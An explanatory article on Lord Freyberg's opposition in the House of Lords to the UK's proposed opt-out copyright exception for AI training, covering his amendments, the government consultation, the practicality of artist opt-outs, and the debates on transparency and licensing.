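# Lord Freyberg's opposition to the UK's proposed copyright exception for AI training

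## Who is Lord Freyberg, and what did the government propose?

Valerian Freyberg, the 3rd Baron Freyberg, is a British hereditary peer who trained in fine art and sat in the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the UK Parliament, until April 2026. From December 2024 he opposed a government proposal to let AI developers copy copyright works to train their models unless the rights holder objected. Ministers called this "rights reservation", while Freyberg and other critics called it an opt-out. The government dropped it as its preferred option in March 2026.

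Freyberg studied at Camberwell College of Arts and took a master's degree at the Slade School of Fine Art in 2006. He had entered the Lords in 1994 as a crossbencher, a member who belongs to no party group. When the House of Lords Act 1999 removed most hereditary peers, his fellow hereditary peers elected him to one of the remaining places, and he then served for three years on the committee that looks after the House's works of art. The House of Lords (Hereditary Peers) Act 2026 abolished the remaining hereditary places, including his, on 29 April 2026.

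He is also an artist member of the Design and Artists Copyright Society (DACS), a collecting society that licenses many visual artists' rights together and shares out the income. DACS stands to gain if AI developers have to buy licences, and it supplied Freyberg with briefing material. He declared his membership in November 2024 and again in the copyright debates that followed.

Lord Freyberg's position is on record in speeches, amendments and written questions in the Lords, not in a personal response to the government's consultation. Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2024) reproduces the speeches from Hansard, the official report of Parliament.

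### The law he was defending

Copyright gives the owner of a book, picture, song or film the right to authorise or forbid certain acts, including copying. Training an AI model usually involves copying on a very large scale. An image generator, for example, may be trained on billions of pictures paired with descriptive keywords, which the developer copies to assemble the collection. Lawyers call the bulk copying of works for analysis by software "text and data mining", or TDM. It needs the owner's permission unless it falls under a copyright exception, a rule that allows a particular use, such as reasonable quotation, without permission.

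The relevant exception is section 29A of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988. It allows researchers to copy works for data analysis without asking the owner, but only for non-commercial research, such as a university linguist's study of a million novels. A company cannot rely on it to build a product to sell. Freyberg told the Lords that other countries regarded the UK framework as a "gold standard" because it balanced owners' rights against uses such as education and non-commercial research, and he called that balance fragile.

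A previous government had already tried to change section 29A. After a consultation in 2021, ministers decided on a broad exception for all commercial text and data mining, including AI training, with no way for copyright owners to opt out, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *UK Government consultation on copyright and AI* (2024). They later abandoned the plan. *UK Government launches consultation on AI and copyright*, by the law firm Reed Smith, attributes the retreat to intense lobbying by the creative industries. Freyberg said the government had realised it lacked the evidence for its decision, and he thought the reversal sensible. Both explanations may be true. Section 29A was still unchanged when Labour took office in July 2024.

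### Second reading and Amendment 60

Freyberg raised the matter on 19 November 2024, four weeks before the new government published its proposal, at the second reading of the Data (Use and Access) Bill, usually shortened to the Data Bill. The bill revived most of an earlier one interrupted by the general election, and it dealt mainly with how organisations may use and share data, not with copyright.

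Much of his speech addressed the Bill's own provisions. He objected to looser rules on automated decisions and to replacing the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, with a commission whose key members a minister would appoint. He also discussed the creative industries, which he said were worth £126 billion a year. He said that evidence to a Lords committee had documented "systematic unauthorised use" of copyright works by the developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. He argued that visual artists were especially exposed, because many already earned far less than the minimum wage and AI systems could now instantly imitate an individual's style without credit or payment. He spoke of documented effects on commission rates and licensing revenue, but gave no figures. He asked for a way for individuals and news publishers to authorise the use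 of their work and license it for a fair fee.

In the speech, Freyberg also objected to the Bill's definition of scientific research for data protection law, which included commercial work. He called this a loophole that profit-driven companies could exploit at the expense of privacy and creative rights.

He returned to the point in committee, where peers go through a bill line by line. Clause 67 defined scientific research as any research that "can reasonably be described as scientific", even if it was privately funded or had a commercial purpose. *Data Use and Access Bill data sharing and data protection*, an account of the committee's 10 December sitting by the Conservative peer Lord Holmes of Richmond, quotes the wording. Freyberg's Amendment 60 would have removed the words on funding and commercial activity. In his explanatory statement, he said this was to prevent commercial ventures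 from benefiting from the copyright exemptions for data mining.

Section 29A covers only non-commercial research. Freyberg worried that if Parliament wrote into one statute that commercial activity could count as scientific research, a company might argue that the same definition should apply in copyright law. It could then claim an exemption meant for universities while training a model for sale. The danger was fairly remote, since clause 67 concerned personal data and section 29A has its own non-commercial restriction, and Freyberg presented it only as a possible unintended consequence. He described his amendment as a probing one, which peers move to get a minister's explanation on the record. He offered to withdraw it if the minister could confirm that the definition did not affect copyright law. If she could not, he wanted her to propose an amendment protecting the existing position in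 the 1988 Act.

Freyberg was also concerned about timing. The government had said it would consult on copyright and AI, and he did not want a definition in an unrelated bill to settle the question first.

Holmes supported him and, according to the Parallel Parliament transcript, asked whether a model built from vast quantities of other people's data, taken without consent or payment, could still count as scientific research. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, was also wary of a definition that might deprive copyright holders of compensation.

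Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, replying for the government, said that research that did not count as scientific under existing law would not count under the Bill either, and that the new reasonableness test would, if anything, narrow the definition. She defended commercial research, citing Covid vaccines, and offered a technical briefing to anyone still unsure, according to Parallel Parliament. Freyberg took her reply as confirmation that there was "no effect on the copyright Act", said he was very reassured, and withdrew the amendment. Jones had also promised something on copyright in the "very, very, very near future", and he welcomed the prospect of a fuller discussion.

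The government's assurance of 10 December covered only how the Data Bill's definition would affect copyright law. It did not commit the government to keeping commercial data mining outside the copyright exceptions, and a week later ministers proposed to include it.

### The consultation of December 2024

The UK Government published *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, a consultation paper, on 17 December 2024 and invited responses until 25 February 2025. The government had three objectives: to let rights holders control the use of their work in AI and seek payment for it; to give developers easy and lawful access to large volumes of online material; and to increase transparency by having developers disclose which works they had used and how they had obtained them.

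The case for changing the law started with the claim that it served neither AI developers nor rights holders. Some developers argued that UK exceptions already covered their training, or that UK law did not apply because they trained abroad. Rights holders rejected both arguments. Litigation was under way, including the picture agency Getty Images' High Court claim against the AI company Stability AI, but ministers expected it to take years and doubted that it would ever fully settle the matter.

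The government's best argument concerned where AI models are trained. Copyright law applies in the country where the copying takes place. According to the consultation paper, the leading developers trained their models in countries with clearer or more permissive rules than the UK's, and so had no duty to respect rights under UK law. On this view, British artists had strong legal rights but earned very little from them, because the companies with the most money to pay for licences were copying abroad. The burden of the law fell instead on small British firms that could not afford to train overseas. If a more permissive rule brought training into the UK, that training would be subject to UK law, including any protections Parliament chose to attach.

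The government weighed four options, numbered from zero, so that the fourth and preferred one bears the confusing label "Option 3".

Leaving the law unchanged would have prolonged the dispute. Copyright owners would still have struggled to enforce their rights or get paid, and developers would still have faced legal risk, which affects new and small companies most. The government did not want this option but still invited views on it.

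Requiring a licence in all cases was the option closest to what rights holders wanted. Developers could have trained on copyright works only with express permission, and companies offering services in the UK could not have avoided the requirement by training abroad. The government accepted that this would give creators a clear route to payment, but objected on practical grounds. Because the EU and the United States had less restrictive laws, it thought investment would probably go there and licensing might not increase at all. It also thought it might be difficult to keep foreign models that fell short of UK standards off the British market. If the rule did keep them out, British users might never get access to some of the most capable models.

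A broad exception without an opt-out would have allowed mining for any purpose with few or no restrictions. Singapore has an express exception this broad, and the government put the American doctrine of "fair use" in the same category. Under fair use, courts decide case by case whether a use needs permission. Developers would have gained the most from a broad exception, but owners would have lost control of their work and the means to charge for it. The government thought this was highly likely to hold back the creative industries, which by its figures contributed £124.8 billion a year to the economy. The exception might also have been hard to reconcile with the UK's obligations under international copyright treaties.

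That left a broad exception with an opt-out, supported by transparency measures. Developers could mine any work they had lawful access to, for any purpose, including commercial ones. Lawful access covered anything on the open internet and material behind a subscription, where the owner could include the value of mining in the price. The exception would not apply where an owner had reserved their rights through an agreed mechanism, which for online works meant a standard machine-readable signal. If any one of a work's owners had reserved their rights, a developer would need a licence, and copying without one would be an infringement.

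Ministers presented this as a way to create a market. They gave the example of a news publisher that reserves the rights in everything it publishes and then negotiates with AI companies for access. Developers could use other material, usually of lower value, under the exception, while the owners of valuable collections would negotiate, helped by disclosures showing which developers were using which works. Collecting societies could reserve rights and license works on behalf of their members. The EU already had a similar exception, in Article 4 of its 2019 copyright directive, so many companies knew the model and already had to comply with it.

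The UK Government undertook not to introduce the exception without measures on transparency and rights reservation, a condition its critics did not always mention. It said the package could take effect once effective, proportionate and accessible technology was in place. It also acknowledged that existing tools for reserving rights had "significant technical limitations", that the EU rule was working unevenly, and that it was unclear how much new licensing that rule had produced. The precise form of any legislation was still open, but the government made its preference clear. The first question in the consultation asked whether respondents agreed that Option 3 was the most likely to meet the objectives.

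For working artists, the important change was to the default. Under section 29A, a company that wanted to mine pictures for profit had to ask first. The proposal would have let it copy them unless the artist opted out. Freyberg's opposition centred on whether artists could do so in practice.

He answered the next day, 18 December, which happened to be both the last day of the Data Bill's committee stage and the day set aside for copyright, as Holmes notes in *Data Use and Access Bill IP, copyright and AI*. Freyberg spoke for a group of amendments on web crawlers and transparency, and ended his speech by attacking the consultation. He said that opt-outs were unworkable and that there was "no objective case" for a new exception. He also rejected the premise that the law was unclear, which he said technology lobbyists were promoting.

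On that last point, the two sides were closer than Freyberg's language suggests. The consultation paper states the same rule he was defending, that copying works to train AI models requires a licence unless an exception applies. Ministers described uncertainty about whether an existing exception covered the training, and about what UK law could do about copying abroad.

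## Why did Freyberg say an opt-out could not work for individual artists?

Freyberg made his fullest case against the opt-out on 30 January 2025, in a short debate in Grand Committee, where peers meet outside the main chamber. Lord Foster of Bath, a Liberal Democrat, had asked what assessment ministers had made of the proposal's effect on creators. In *Creative Industries*, the record of his speech, Freyberg called the proposal a "dangerous inversion of copyright principles" because artists would have to act to keep a protection they had always had by default.

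This is an accurate account of the law. Better tools cannot answer the objection, because it is about who has to act. The trade body UK Music made the same objection in its consultation response, saying that consent "must be obtained, never assumed" (quoted in the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

Lord Vallance of Balham, the science minister, replied that artists held copyright but often could not control how others used their work or get paid for it, especially if they were new or solo artists, according to Parallel Parliament's *Creative Industries* (2025). Freyberg had similarly told the Lords in December that individual artists could not afford to sue. So the proposal would have weakened a right that few artists could enforce alone. That right was still worth having, because a collecting society can negotiate a licence on the strength of its members'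 legal claims, and it has much less to sell if developers may lawfully copy the work of every member who forgot to opt out.

### Time, money and legal help

Freyberg argued that an opt-out would overwhelm visual artists, most of whom work for themselves, with technical and legal decisions that a company would leave to its staff. To show how little money they had to spare, he cited University of Glasgow research that found a median income of £12,500, down 47% since 2010, and an income of only £17,500 for "even successful artists".

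The £12,500 figure is accurate, but it leaves out wages from other jobs. CREATe's *New Report* (2024), a summary by the Glasgow research centre that ran the study, gives it as the median self-employed income of people whose main occupation is visual art. The 47.5% fall between 2010 and 2023 is adjusted for inflation. In cash, the median fell by about 22%, from the £16,000 that the University of Glasgow's *Research into artists’ earnings reveals falling incomes and significant pay disparities* (2024) gives for 2010. The same press release puts the fall at 40%, which matches neither calculation. Freyberg misdescribed the £17,500 figure, which is the median for artists who work several jobs and does not measure success.

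Some of the decline could also reflect who answered the surveys, although CREATe groups people by main occupation to make such comparisons fair. CREATe's *The Artists Earning Survey 2024* (2024) describes its 1,451 respondents as members of DACS, which commissioned and paid for the research, though CREATe carried it out independently. The 2010 baseline comes from a larger survey from 2011, *Copyright Contracts and Earnings of Visual Creators* (posted online in 2020), which also covered designers. The low level of income looks more secure, because a separate survey, Creative United's *Understanding UK Artists’ Livelihoods*, also found a median of £12,500 for 2024, even after adding artistic income such as teaching.

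Amy Thomas and Arthur Ehlinger, who led the Glasgow research, attributed much of the damage to Covid and Brexit and warned against looking only at AI. In this speech, Freyberg argued that people on such incomes cannot hire lawyers or spend days on paperwork, and he did not blame AI for the fall in incomes. His argument depends more on how low those incomes are than on how they have changed.

*Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) gives more direct evidence on whether artists could manage an opt-out. It surveyed 203 artists about robots.txt, a text file in which a website's owner lists which crawlers should stay away from which pages. About 59% had never heard of it. After reading a short explanation, three-quarters of this group said they would probably use it. Of the 38 artists who already knew about it and had their own websites, 27 had never used it, most often because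 they did not know how.

The researchers then examined 1,182 artists' websites. Most used one of eight commercial hosting services, and only the paid version of Wix let customers edit the file directly, which none of the Wix artists had done. Squarespace let artists opt out with a single button, but only 49 of its 293 artists had used it.

The Squarespace figure suggests that a simple tool would not be enough. Liu and colleagues blame low awareness and poor explanation of what the button does. But they also found that one host, Carbonmade, disallowed two AI crawlers on every customer's site by default, which protected its artists from those crawlers without any effort from them. The burden Freyberg described is therefore real, but hosting companies could take on much of it. The website sample came from two American associations, and over half the survey respondents lived in North America,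 so the figures for British artists may differ.

Lord Black of Brentwood, deputy chairman of the Telegraph Media Group, extended the argument to large companies. He told the January debate that over 40% of the top 100 English-language news sites blocked no AI crawlers, although they had the knowledge and resources to do so. This is weaker evidence than it looks, since some publishers let crawlers in because they have sold access to AI companies. Liu and colleagues counted 484 popular sites that had removed their restrictions on OpenAI's training crawler, many of them owned by publishers that had signed licensing deals with OpenAI.

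### The museum visitor's photograph

Freyberg's best example was a museum visitor who photographs the work of an artist who has opted out, then posts the picture on social media. He said the opt-out would become meaningless "within seconds of a single smartphone click", but that depends on what the opt-out is attached to.

A painter who shows a picture on her own website can press the host's AI-blocking button, which adds a list of AI crawlers to the site's robots.txt file. A crawler that obeys the file reads it and leaves without copying the page. Obeying is voluntary, but most large operators' crawlers do. Liu and colleagues ran two test sites for six months, and seven of the nine AI crawlers that arrived unprompted complied, including OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot. ByteDance's crawler fetched the file and ignored it. The researchers also tested 23 smaller services that fetch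 web pages to answer a chatbot user's request, and 20 of them never checked the file.

A museum visitor might photograph the painting and post the picture on a social network. The painter's robots.txt file covers only addresses on her own site. A crawler that finds the photograph will check the social network's file, which she does not control. The network may also train its own models on users' posts under its terms of service. The visitor cannot license someone else's painting, but the posted image does not identify the painter.

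The painter could instead attach her reservation to the work, for example by writing "do not train" into an image file's metadata, the descriptive information stored inside the file and copied with it. This fails here because the visitor's phone made a new file without her instruction. It often fails even when someone reposts the painter's own file, because many platforms strip metadata on upload. The Association of Photographers told the government that such data "cannot be locked".

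A registry has a better chance of working. The painter would register the picture, and developers would check the images they had collected against the register before training. Recognition software could match the visitor's photograph to the painting, though glare or an odd angle would cause some misses. The record industry body BPI told the government that platforms already use this technique to catch infringing music uploads, and that the makers of the Stable Audio Open model used it to remove copyrighted music from a training set. The tools for AI opt-outs in general are less advanced. Some AI companies and dataset owners accept notices from rights holders, and by March 2026 the European Commission had commissioned a feasibility study for a central register.

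A registry's usefulness would also depend on how widely the law applied its reservations. According to the UK Government, creators wanted a reservation made in one place to bind every developer and cover every copy of the work, while many AI developers wanted reservations to count only at the point of collection, preferably through signals on the website. The museum photograph would have been available for training under the developers' rule, but not under the creators' rule, provided somebody could identify it. Freyberg said artists would have to choose between unwanted training and a ban on photography in museums. That was a fair description given the tools of 2025, but a working registry and a broad legal rule would have given artists a third option.

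### Staying visible in search

Artists need clients to find them, and Freyberg said they could not block AI companies without also disappearing from search engines. He called distinguishing between welcome visibility and unwanted scraping "a technical impossibility".

That was already untrue of Google, the largest search engine. Its crawler collects pages for more than one purpose, but a site owner can use a separate label, Google-Extended, in the robots.txt file to ask Google not to train on the site's pages while keeping them in search results. Apple offers an equivalent, and OpenAI runs separate crawlers for training and search.

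Artists have to rely on the companies' own definitions and promises. Google still collects the page, and it can change what the label means. Liu and colleagues point to evidence that Google-Extended did not at first keep content out of training for Google's AI-generated search results. An artist who does not trust the label can block Google's crawler, but then the site may well drop out of search, the penalty Freyberg feared. In December he had made the point more carefully, saying only that the most common tools could not make the distinction, and he backed an amendment to stop search engines from penalising sites that refused AI crawlers.

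The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, has been working on a standard that would let a site owner allow search but refuse training, without having to list every company's crawler. In March 2026 its working group still disagreed about how to treat AI systems that look up web pages to answer a question. The standard could still be completed, but it would be voluntary, so it would protect artists only from companies that choose to follow it.

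### Thousands of pictures, and models already trained

Freyberg gave the committee the example of a professional photographer who takes thousands of pictures a day. Each picture is a separate copyright work, and he said that protecting all the pictures from one day would take weeks of administration.

Photographers would not have to opt out each picture on their own websites separately. A two-line entry in robots.txt can cover an entire site, and ordinary photo software can add the same metadata to a whole folder of images. Freyberg's example also included pictures in cloud storage, but the proposed exception would not normally have applied to those, because it covered only material to which the developer had lawful access.

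Artists with many pictures face a serious obstacle when a company or registry demands a separate notice for each one. The Creators' Rights Alliance, an umbrella group, told the government that opting out large volumes of work would be "impossible" for individuals. A collecting society such as DACS could spare its members this work by reserving rights for all of them together. But Alina Trapova pointed out, in a response for University College London's Institute of Brand and Innovation Law, that it was unsettled whether the law should accept such blanket reservations. Artists who belonged to no society would still have had to reserve their rights themselves.

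The problem of existing models is the closest to unsolvable on Freyberg's list. He spoke of "retrospective futility" because developers had already trained on vast archives of artists' work. A robots.txt entry added today has no effect on a copy taken in 2021. A registry could keep a picture out of the next model, even if the developer already held a copy, but it would not change the models already in use. Developers opposed even this limited protection. OpenAI told the government that reservations with effect at any time would create "a cycle of verification, removal, and retraining".

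But a licensing rule for future training, which Freyberg preferred, would not affect existing models either. The objection is a good reason to pursue payment for past copying, but it does not count against an opt-out in particular.

### The European warning

In his speech of 18 December 2024, Freyberg said Europe's opt-outs had failed to protect creators, forcing the EU to add transparency requirements in its AI Act. By January he said the Act itself showed "insurmountable technical and legal barriers".

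The December version correctly places the AI Act after the 2019 directive that created the opt-out. The Act required providers of general-purpose models to adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and to publish a summary of their training material. Those requirements do not show that the opt-out had failed, since disclosure could equally be a way of making it work. The January version is wrong. The duties took effect in August 2025, so there was no evidence from them in January, and the Act keeps the opt-out. Its recitals confirm that a developer needs permission to mine works whose owners have validly reserved their rights.

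A later German case supports Freyberg's argument better than the evidence he had at the time. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a non-profit organisation that compiled a public dataset of more than 5.85 billion image-text pairs for training AI. LAION had downloaded one of his photographs from a picture agency whose website prohibited automated downloading, according to Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V*. The lower court thought the agency's ban was probably a valid opt-out, but the Higher Regional Court in Hamburg disagreed in December 2025. It held that an opt-out written in ordinary language was not machine-readable by the standards of 2021, when LAION used the picture, according to Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)*.

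Kneschke's opt-out failed even though his photograph was on a professional agency's site with a written ban on scraping. That is close to what Freyberg predicted for artists with fewer resources, but the case is limited evidence for his argument. The court also found that LAION could rely on a separate exception for scientific research, so even a perfect opt-out might not have protected the photograph. And the ruling depended on the technology of 2021, whereas current language models can easily read a sentence that forbids scraping. If courts come to accept such sentences as valid, opting out will become much easier for artists with no technical knowledge. The judgment is not final. Freshfields, a law firm, notes that the court allowed a further appeal, and Hogan Lovells lists the case as pending before Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

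Courts elsewhere have set different standards for a valid opt-out. Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* contrasts a 2024 Amsterdam decision, which required a reservation of rights that automated systems could detect and process in practice, with a Danish ruling of October 2025 that a ban in a publicly accessible web policy could be enough. Neither case was about AI training, but more than six years after the directive, an artist still could not be sure which words or code would count across the EU.

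Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to making their crawlers follow robots.txt and to respecting opt-outs in metadata. "Insurmountable" is too strong a word for the barriers, since European regulators are still working to remove them, but British ministers had no finished European system to copy.

### What if opting out were easy?

The government responded to these difficulties by saying it would not introduce the exception until rights reservation worked. Freyberg did not trust this assurance. Parallel Parliament records that in December he called the term "rights reservation" a "cynical rebranding" of the opt-out and said that no truly feasible system was operating anywhere in the world. He also objected that ministers alone would judge whether the tools were good enough.

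Foster took up the last point in January and asked for rights holders to have a formal role in approving any system. Vallance did not offer one, but said that the tools had to be simple enough for an individual to use and that the existing ones "are not good enough yet but coming along very fast".

Some opt-out tools did improve. In July 2025 Cloudflare, a company that manages traffic for many websites, launched a service that blocks AI crawlers by default. It blocks them at the network level, so it does not rely on their operators to respect opt-outs, but it cannot protect copies on other people's sites. In March 2026 the UK Government welcomed the pace of development but accepted that current tools did not meet all rights holders' needs. It also noted that individuals might lack the time, resources and knowledge to adopt new standards.

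In their responses to the consultation, several AI developers thought opting out could be made easy, and opposed the plan because so many copyright owners would then do it that the exception would be of little use. Creators expected opting out to stay difficult, which would leave much of the work of small creators available and make the result resemble an exception with no opt-out. The government said it could not forecast which would happen. An easy opt-out would have met most of Freyberg's practical objections, but it would also have left ministers with much less reason to change the law.

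## What did Freyberg want instead?

Freyberg wanted Parliament to keep the rule that developers must get permission before copying an artist's work, and to make it enforceable. Developers would have to disclose what they had copied. Artists and their collecting societies could then work out which companies owed them money, and companies would have a reason to buy licences because unlicensed copying would be easier to detect. For this to work, UK copyright law would also have to cover training done abroad. Freyberg made that point in December 2024 but afterwards left it largely to others.

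### Amendments 204, 205 and 206

Baroness Kidron, a crossbencher and film director, tabled three amendments to the Data Bill that would have put this plan into law, and Freyberg co-signed them. He explained them to the committee on 18 December 2024, in a speech that Parallel Parliament reproduces.

Amendment 204 would have required operators of web crawlers and general-purpose AI models to comply with UK copyright law if they marketed their products in the UK, wherever they had done the training. For example, a company that copied a British illustrator's drawings to train a model in California would have had to respect her UK copyright to sell the model in Britain. Freyberg said the amendment would also make clear that developers owed payment at every stage, from the first training on a vast general collection to fine-tuning on a smaller set of works to give the model a particular skill or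 style.

This was the most ambitious of the three, and it addressed the government's best argument, that developers could avoid UK law by training elsewhere. It also resembled the consultation's compulsory licensing option, which ministers had rejected partly because companies might keep their best models out of Britain. In *Submission to the Data (Use and Access) Bill*, Kidron replied that technology firms had often made this threat without foundation. She pointed out that the Online Safety Act already applies to foreign services with links to the UK. The Act shows that Parliament can write such a rule, but it is weaker evidence of how AI companies would respond to having to pay for their training data.

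Amendment 205 would have made operators disclose who ran each crawler and what it was for, because artists need this information to decide which crawlers to refuse. It would also have stopped search engines from demoting or removing sites that refused AI crawlers. Kidron's later version also required separate crawlers for separate purposes, so that a company could not collect a page for search and then train on it.

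Amendment 206 would have required developers to disclose the web addresses from which they had copied training data, when they had copied it, what type of data it was, and enough information to identify individual works. They would have had to keep these records up to date and show them to rights holders on request. Freyberg did not think artists should have to rely on leaks to defend their rights. He cited American litigation over the image generator Midjourney, in which a leak had revealed the names of more than 16,000 artists whose work the company had allegedly used.

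Kidron's reworked clauses, which the Lords later voted into the Bill, added penalties. The Information Commissioner's Office could have fined companies that failed to comply, and copyright owners could have sued them.

### Would artists license their work, and would anyone pay?

Freyberg told the committee that 84% of respondents to a DACS survey of its members would join a scheme that paid them when an AI company used their work with their consent. Reema Selhi, DACS's head of policy, later put the number surveyed at 1,000 in evidence to the Lords Communications and Digital Committee (*AI and copyright*, transcript, 2025).

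The survey is reasonable evidence that many DACS members object to unpaid use more than to AI itself. It doesn't show what visual artists in general think, because the respondents had already joined an organisation that collects money for them, and artists with strong views on AI were probably more likely to answer. Neither Freyberg nor Selhi mentioned a price when quoting the figure, and artists who said yes might still turn down a low offer, such as £20 a year.

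The survey also covered only the sellers. Selhi told the committee that DACS had approached almost every company that makes image generators, and that many had preferred to wait for the outcome of the government's consultation. DACS has its own bank of about 200,000 high-quality images, some from the Andy Warhol Foundation and unavailable elsewhere. No AI company had offered to pay for it, and Selhi thought this was because the companies believed they could probably get the content elsewhere for free. Her account supports Freyberg's view that the proposed exception was discouraging licensing. But some companies that said they would wait may have been politely refusing, and 200,000 images may be worth little to a company that trains on billions.

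A collective licence is meant to make permission easier to buy. Artists would authorise DACS to license their work for training, and DACS would offer developers a blanket licence, a single permission covering all those artists. The developer would pay a fee and report what it had used. DACS would deduct its costs and share out the rest. The Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA), which DACS owns jointly with three other societies, has run blanket licences for 40 years, mainly for copying from books, journals and magazines.

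In December 2025 the CLA was planning to launch a licence for generative AI within the next year. It would cover only text, which developers could use for training, fine-tuning and systems that look up documents to answer a question. Authors and publishers could choose whether to join. DACS and PICSEL, the other visual artists' society in the CLA, had not joined because they could not tell where developers were getting images. A painting might appear on a book cover, in a gallery's catalogue or in a stranger's photograph, and DACS could not work out a fair fee without knowing the source.

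On 19 May 2025 Freyberg called transparency "the gateway to fair licensing", according to Parallel Parliament. The CLA's experience with pictures supports his claim, but the agency had designed a licence for text without any disclosure law, and large rights holders were already selling access. Ed Newton-Rex, who runs Fairly Trained, a non-profit that campaigns for creators' rights, told the committee that AI companies and rights holders had made at least 30 very large deals before 2025. HarperCollins had licensed books at $5,000 each, and Stability AI, where Newton-Rex used to work, had licensed 800,000 songs for a share of revenue.

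Individual artists gain little from most of these deals. Selhi distinguished a copyright licence from a "content deal", in which an AI company pays an image bank for access to good files and their descriptions, as Perplexity had done with Getty Images. In June 2026 Getty announced an agreement with OpenAI. In *Why is the world's largest image library partnering with OpenAI?*, Gould (2026) describes it as a display agreement and asks what it means for the fair treatment of artists. A painter who has never supplied pictures to Getty has no obvious claim to a share.

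Freyberg did not estimate how much a collective licence would pay artists. If developers paid DACS £10 million a year and it divided the money equally among the 150,000 artists it represents worldwide, each would receive about £67 before costs. Some could earn much more from individual deals. Selhi described fashion houses that license a young artist's whole collection for its look, and thought AI companies might do the same for fine-tuning.

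Freyberg also backed the "smart fund", a separate proposal for a levy to compensate artists and performers when people copy their work for private use. He cited a Dutch scheme that pays artists when museum visitors photograph their work. Lord Clement-Jones told peers that collecting societies estimated a British version could raise £250 million to £300 million a year. A smart fund might have paid the painter in Freyberg's museum example for the visitor's snapshot, but it would not have given an AI company permission to train on the snapshot.

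### Trade secrets

On 28 January 2025, at the Bill's report stage, Freyberg asked the minister to confirm that developers would have to disclose their sources even without an opt-out. The government had offered disclosure and the opt-out as a package, but they are easy to separate. An artist can use a list of copied works to sue, to negotiate a licence or to check whether a developer has respected her opt-out. Baroness Stowell of Beeston, a Conservative whose committee had examined AI and copyright, said in the same debate that Kidron's amendments could work under either system, as Parallel Parliament records.

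Technology companies objected that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. Freyberg said he understood the business need, and proposed that companies give the information in confidence to creators' representatives, who could use it to arrange licences. Kidron conceded less in her reply to the Computer and Communications Industry Association UK, which represents very large technology firms and had warned that disclosure could even threaten the security of AI models. She said that the valuable secrets lay in how a company curates and weights its data, and that each copyright owner would learn only about their own work.

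Lord Berkeley of Knighton, a composer on the same side of the debate, told the Lords on 11 June that AI firms' competitive advantage now came mainly from their training data, far more than from their algorithms, according to Westminster Brief. If so, a full public list would help rivals, which makes the trade-secrets objection harder to dismiss. Newton-Rex doubted there was much to hide, because companies mostly train on the same material. He said that when Stability AI wanted to know what music data it could license, a consultant drew up the list in an afternoon. He thought companies kept quiet mainly because they feared lawsuits.

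Newton-Rex also opposed confidential disclosure, since most rights holders, especially individuals, would never see the information. Freyberg proposed confidential access in January, but in June he supported Berkeley's amendment, which would have required companies to state publicly which copyright works they had used and how they had obtained them. Companies would not have had to list works they had licensed, so they could have kept their sources private by paying for them. This was a good incentive to license works, and the amendment would have served artists who belonged to no society better than Freyberg's January proposal.

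### Does LAION prove that disclosure is feasible?

On 12 May, Freyberg disputed the claim that disclosure was technically impossible. His speech appears in Parallel Parliament's *Employment Rights Bill*, a page collecting his exchanges with Clement-Jones. He cited the image dataset compiled by LAION, the German non-profit that Robert Kneschke sued. He said that LAION documented over 5 billion images in "granular detail" and that companies already searched the dataset for particular owners' pictures. In his view, this "irrefutably" proved that transparency was possible at scale.

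LAION does prove that a developer can keep a list. Newton-Rex told the committee that LAION started with Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, found the code on each page that pointed to an image, and fetched the image from that address, so it needed the addresses to collect the images. He said AI companies normally keep such records because they will want them when they train their next model. This is a good answer to developers' complaint, relayed by Viscount Colville of Culross, that recording every address would be ruinously expensive. Cleaning up the records for outsiders would still cost something, and Selhi accepted that DACS might have to settle for a less costly form of disclosure than the ten-point scheme it had proposed.

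LAION is a good model for recording sources, but Amendment 206 required more. LAION lists image links and captions, not rights holders. The museum visitor's photograph would appear under the social network's address, perhaps with the caption "great day out", and the painter could find it only by searching for the image itself. The list also does not show which companies trained on it. Freyberg had made a similar criticism in December, when he said that "Have I Been Trained?", a tool for finding works in training datasets, gave only "surface-level information" because artists could not learn who had used their work or how.

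### Precedents in other laws

On 2 June Freyberg said that 31 US states had passed AI laws and had introduced 550 new bills that year. He argued that those states understood that transparency helped innovation, according to Parallel Parliament. But his figures covered AI laws of every kind. The 31 would include a state that had only banned deepfakes in election campaigns, even though artists would learn nothing about training data from such a law. In the same speech he said the latest amendment imposed "no regulatory burden", but it would be a burden to compile and disclose the records it required.

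He found a closer precedent in British law. On 11 June, according to Parallel Parliament, he told peers that Regulation 16 of the rules on collecting societies already required users of copyright works to report what they had used, and that Berkeley's amendment would "simply extend this proven principle" to AI companies. The comparison helps to show that reporting is a normal part of licensing. Selhi similarly said that other licensees already supplied much of the information DACS wanted from AI companies.

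"Simply extend" understates the change, however. Berkeley's amendment would have created a new kind of duty, though there are good reasons for it. A licensee that reports to a collecting society has usually agreed to pay, and its reports help the society divide the money. The amendment was aimed at companies without licences, which would have had to publish evidence that copyright owners could use against them in court.

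### Lord Tarassenko and the start-ups

According to Freyberg's speech of 12 May, Lord Tarassenko, a crossbencher who has spent years developing algorithms for NHS data, thought the amendments would damage British AI start-ups while sparing large American companies. The worry is plausible, because a large company can spread the cost of lawyers and record-keeping over a huge business and can more easily train its models where the law suits it than a start-up can.

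Freyberg called the warning "entirely backwards" and said that transparency would level the playing field, but he offered no evidence about start-ups' costs. Newton-Rex later gave the committee some evidence for Freyberg's view, saying he knew of investors who had refused to back companies because those companies paid for training data and their competitors did not. A disclosure rule that pushed everyone towards paying would help those companies and hurt start-ups that rely on scraped data. It would help British firms only if it applied as firmly to their foreign rivals.

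### Was the law already clear?

Freyberg insisted that the law was already clear and needed enforcing. He had a strong case on copying in the UK, because section 29A does not cover commercial training. His case on copying abroad was weaker. In his speech of 18 December, he called the supposed lack of clarity "completely untrue", but he had just recommended Amendment 204 because it would "settle ongoing arguments" about whether UK law applied to training in other countries. Stowell was more accurate in saying that the principles were clear but applying them to AI was complex.

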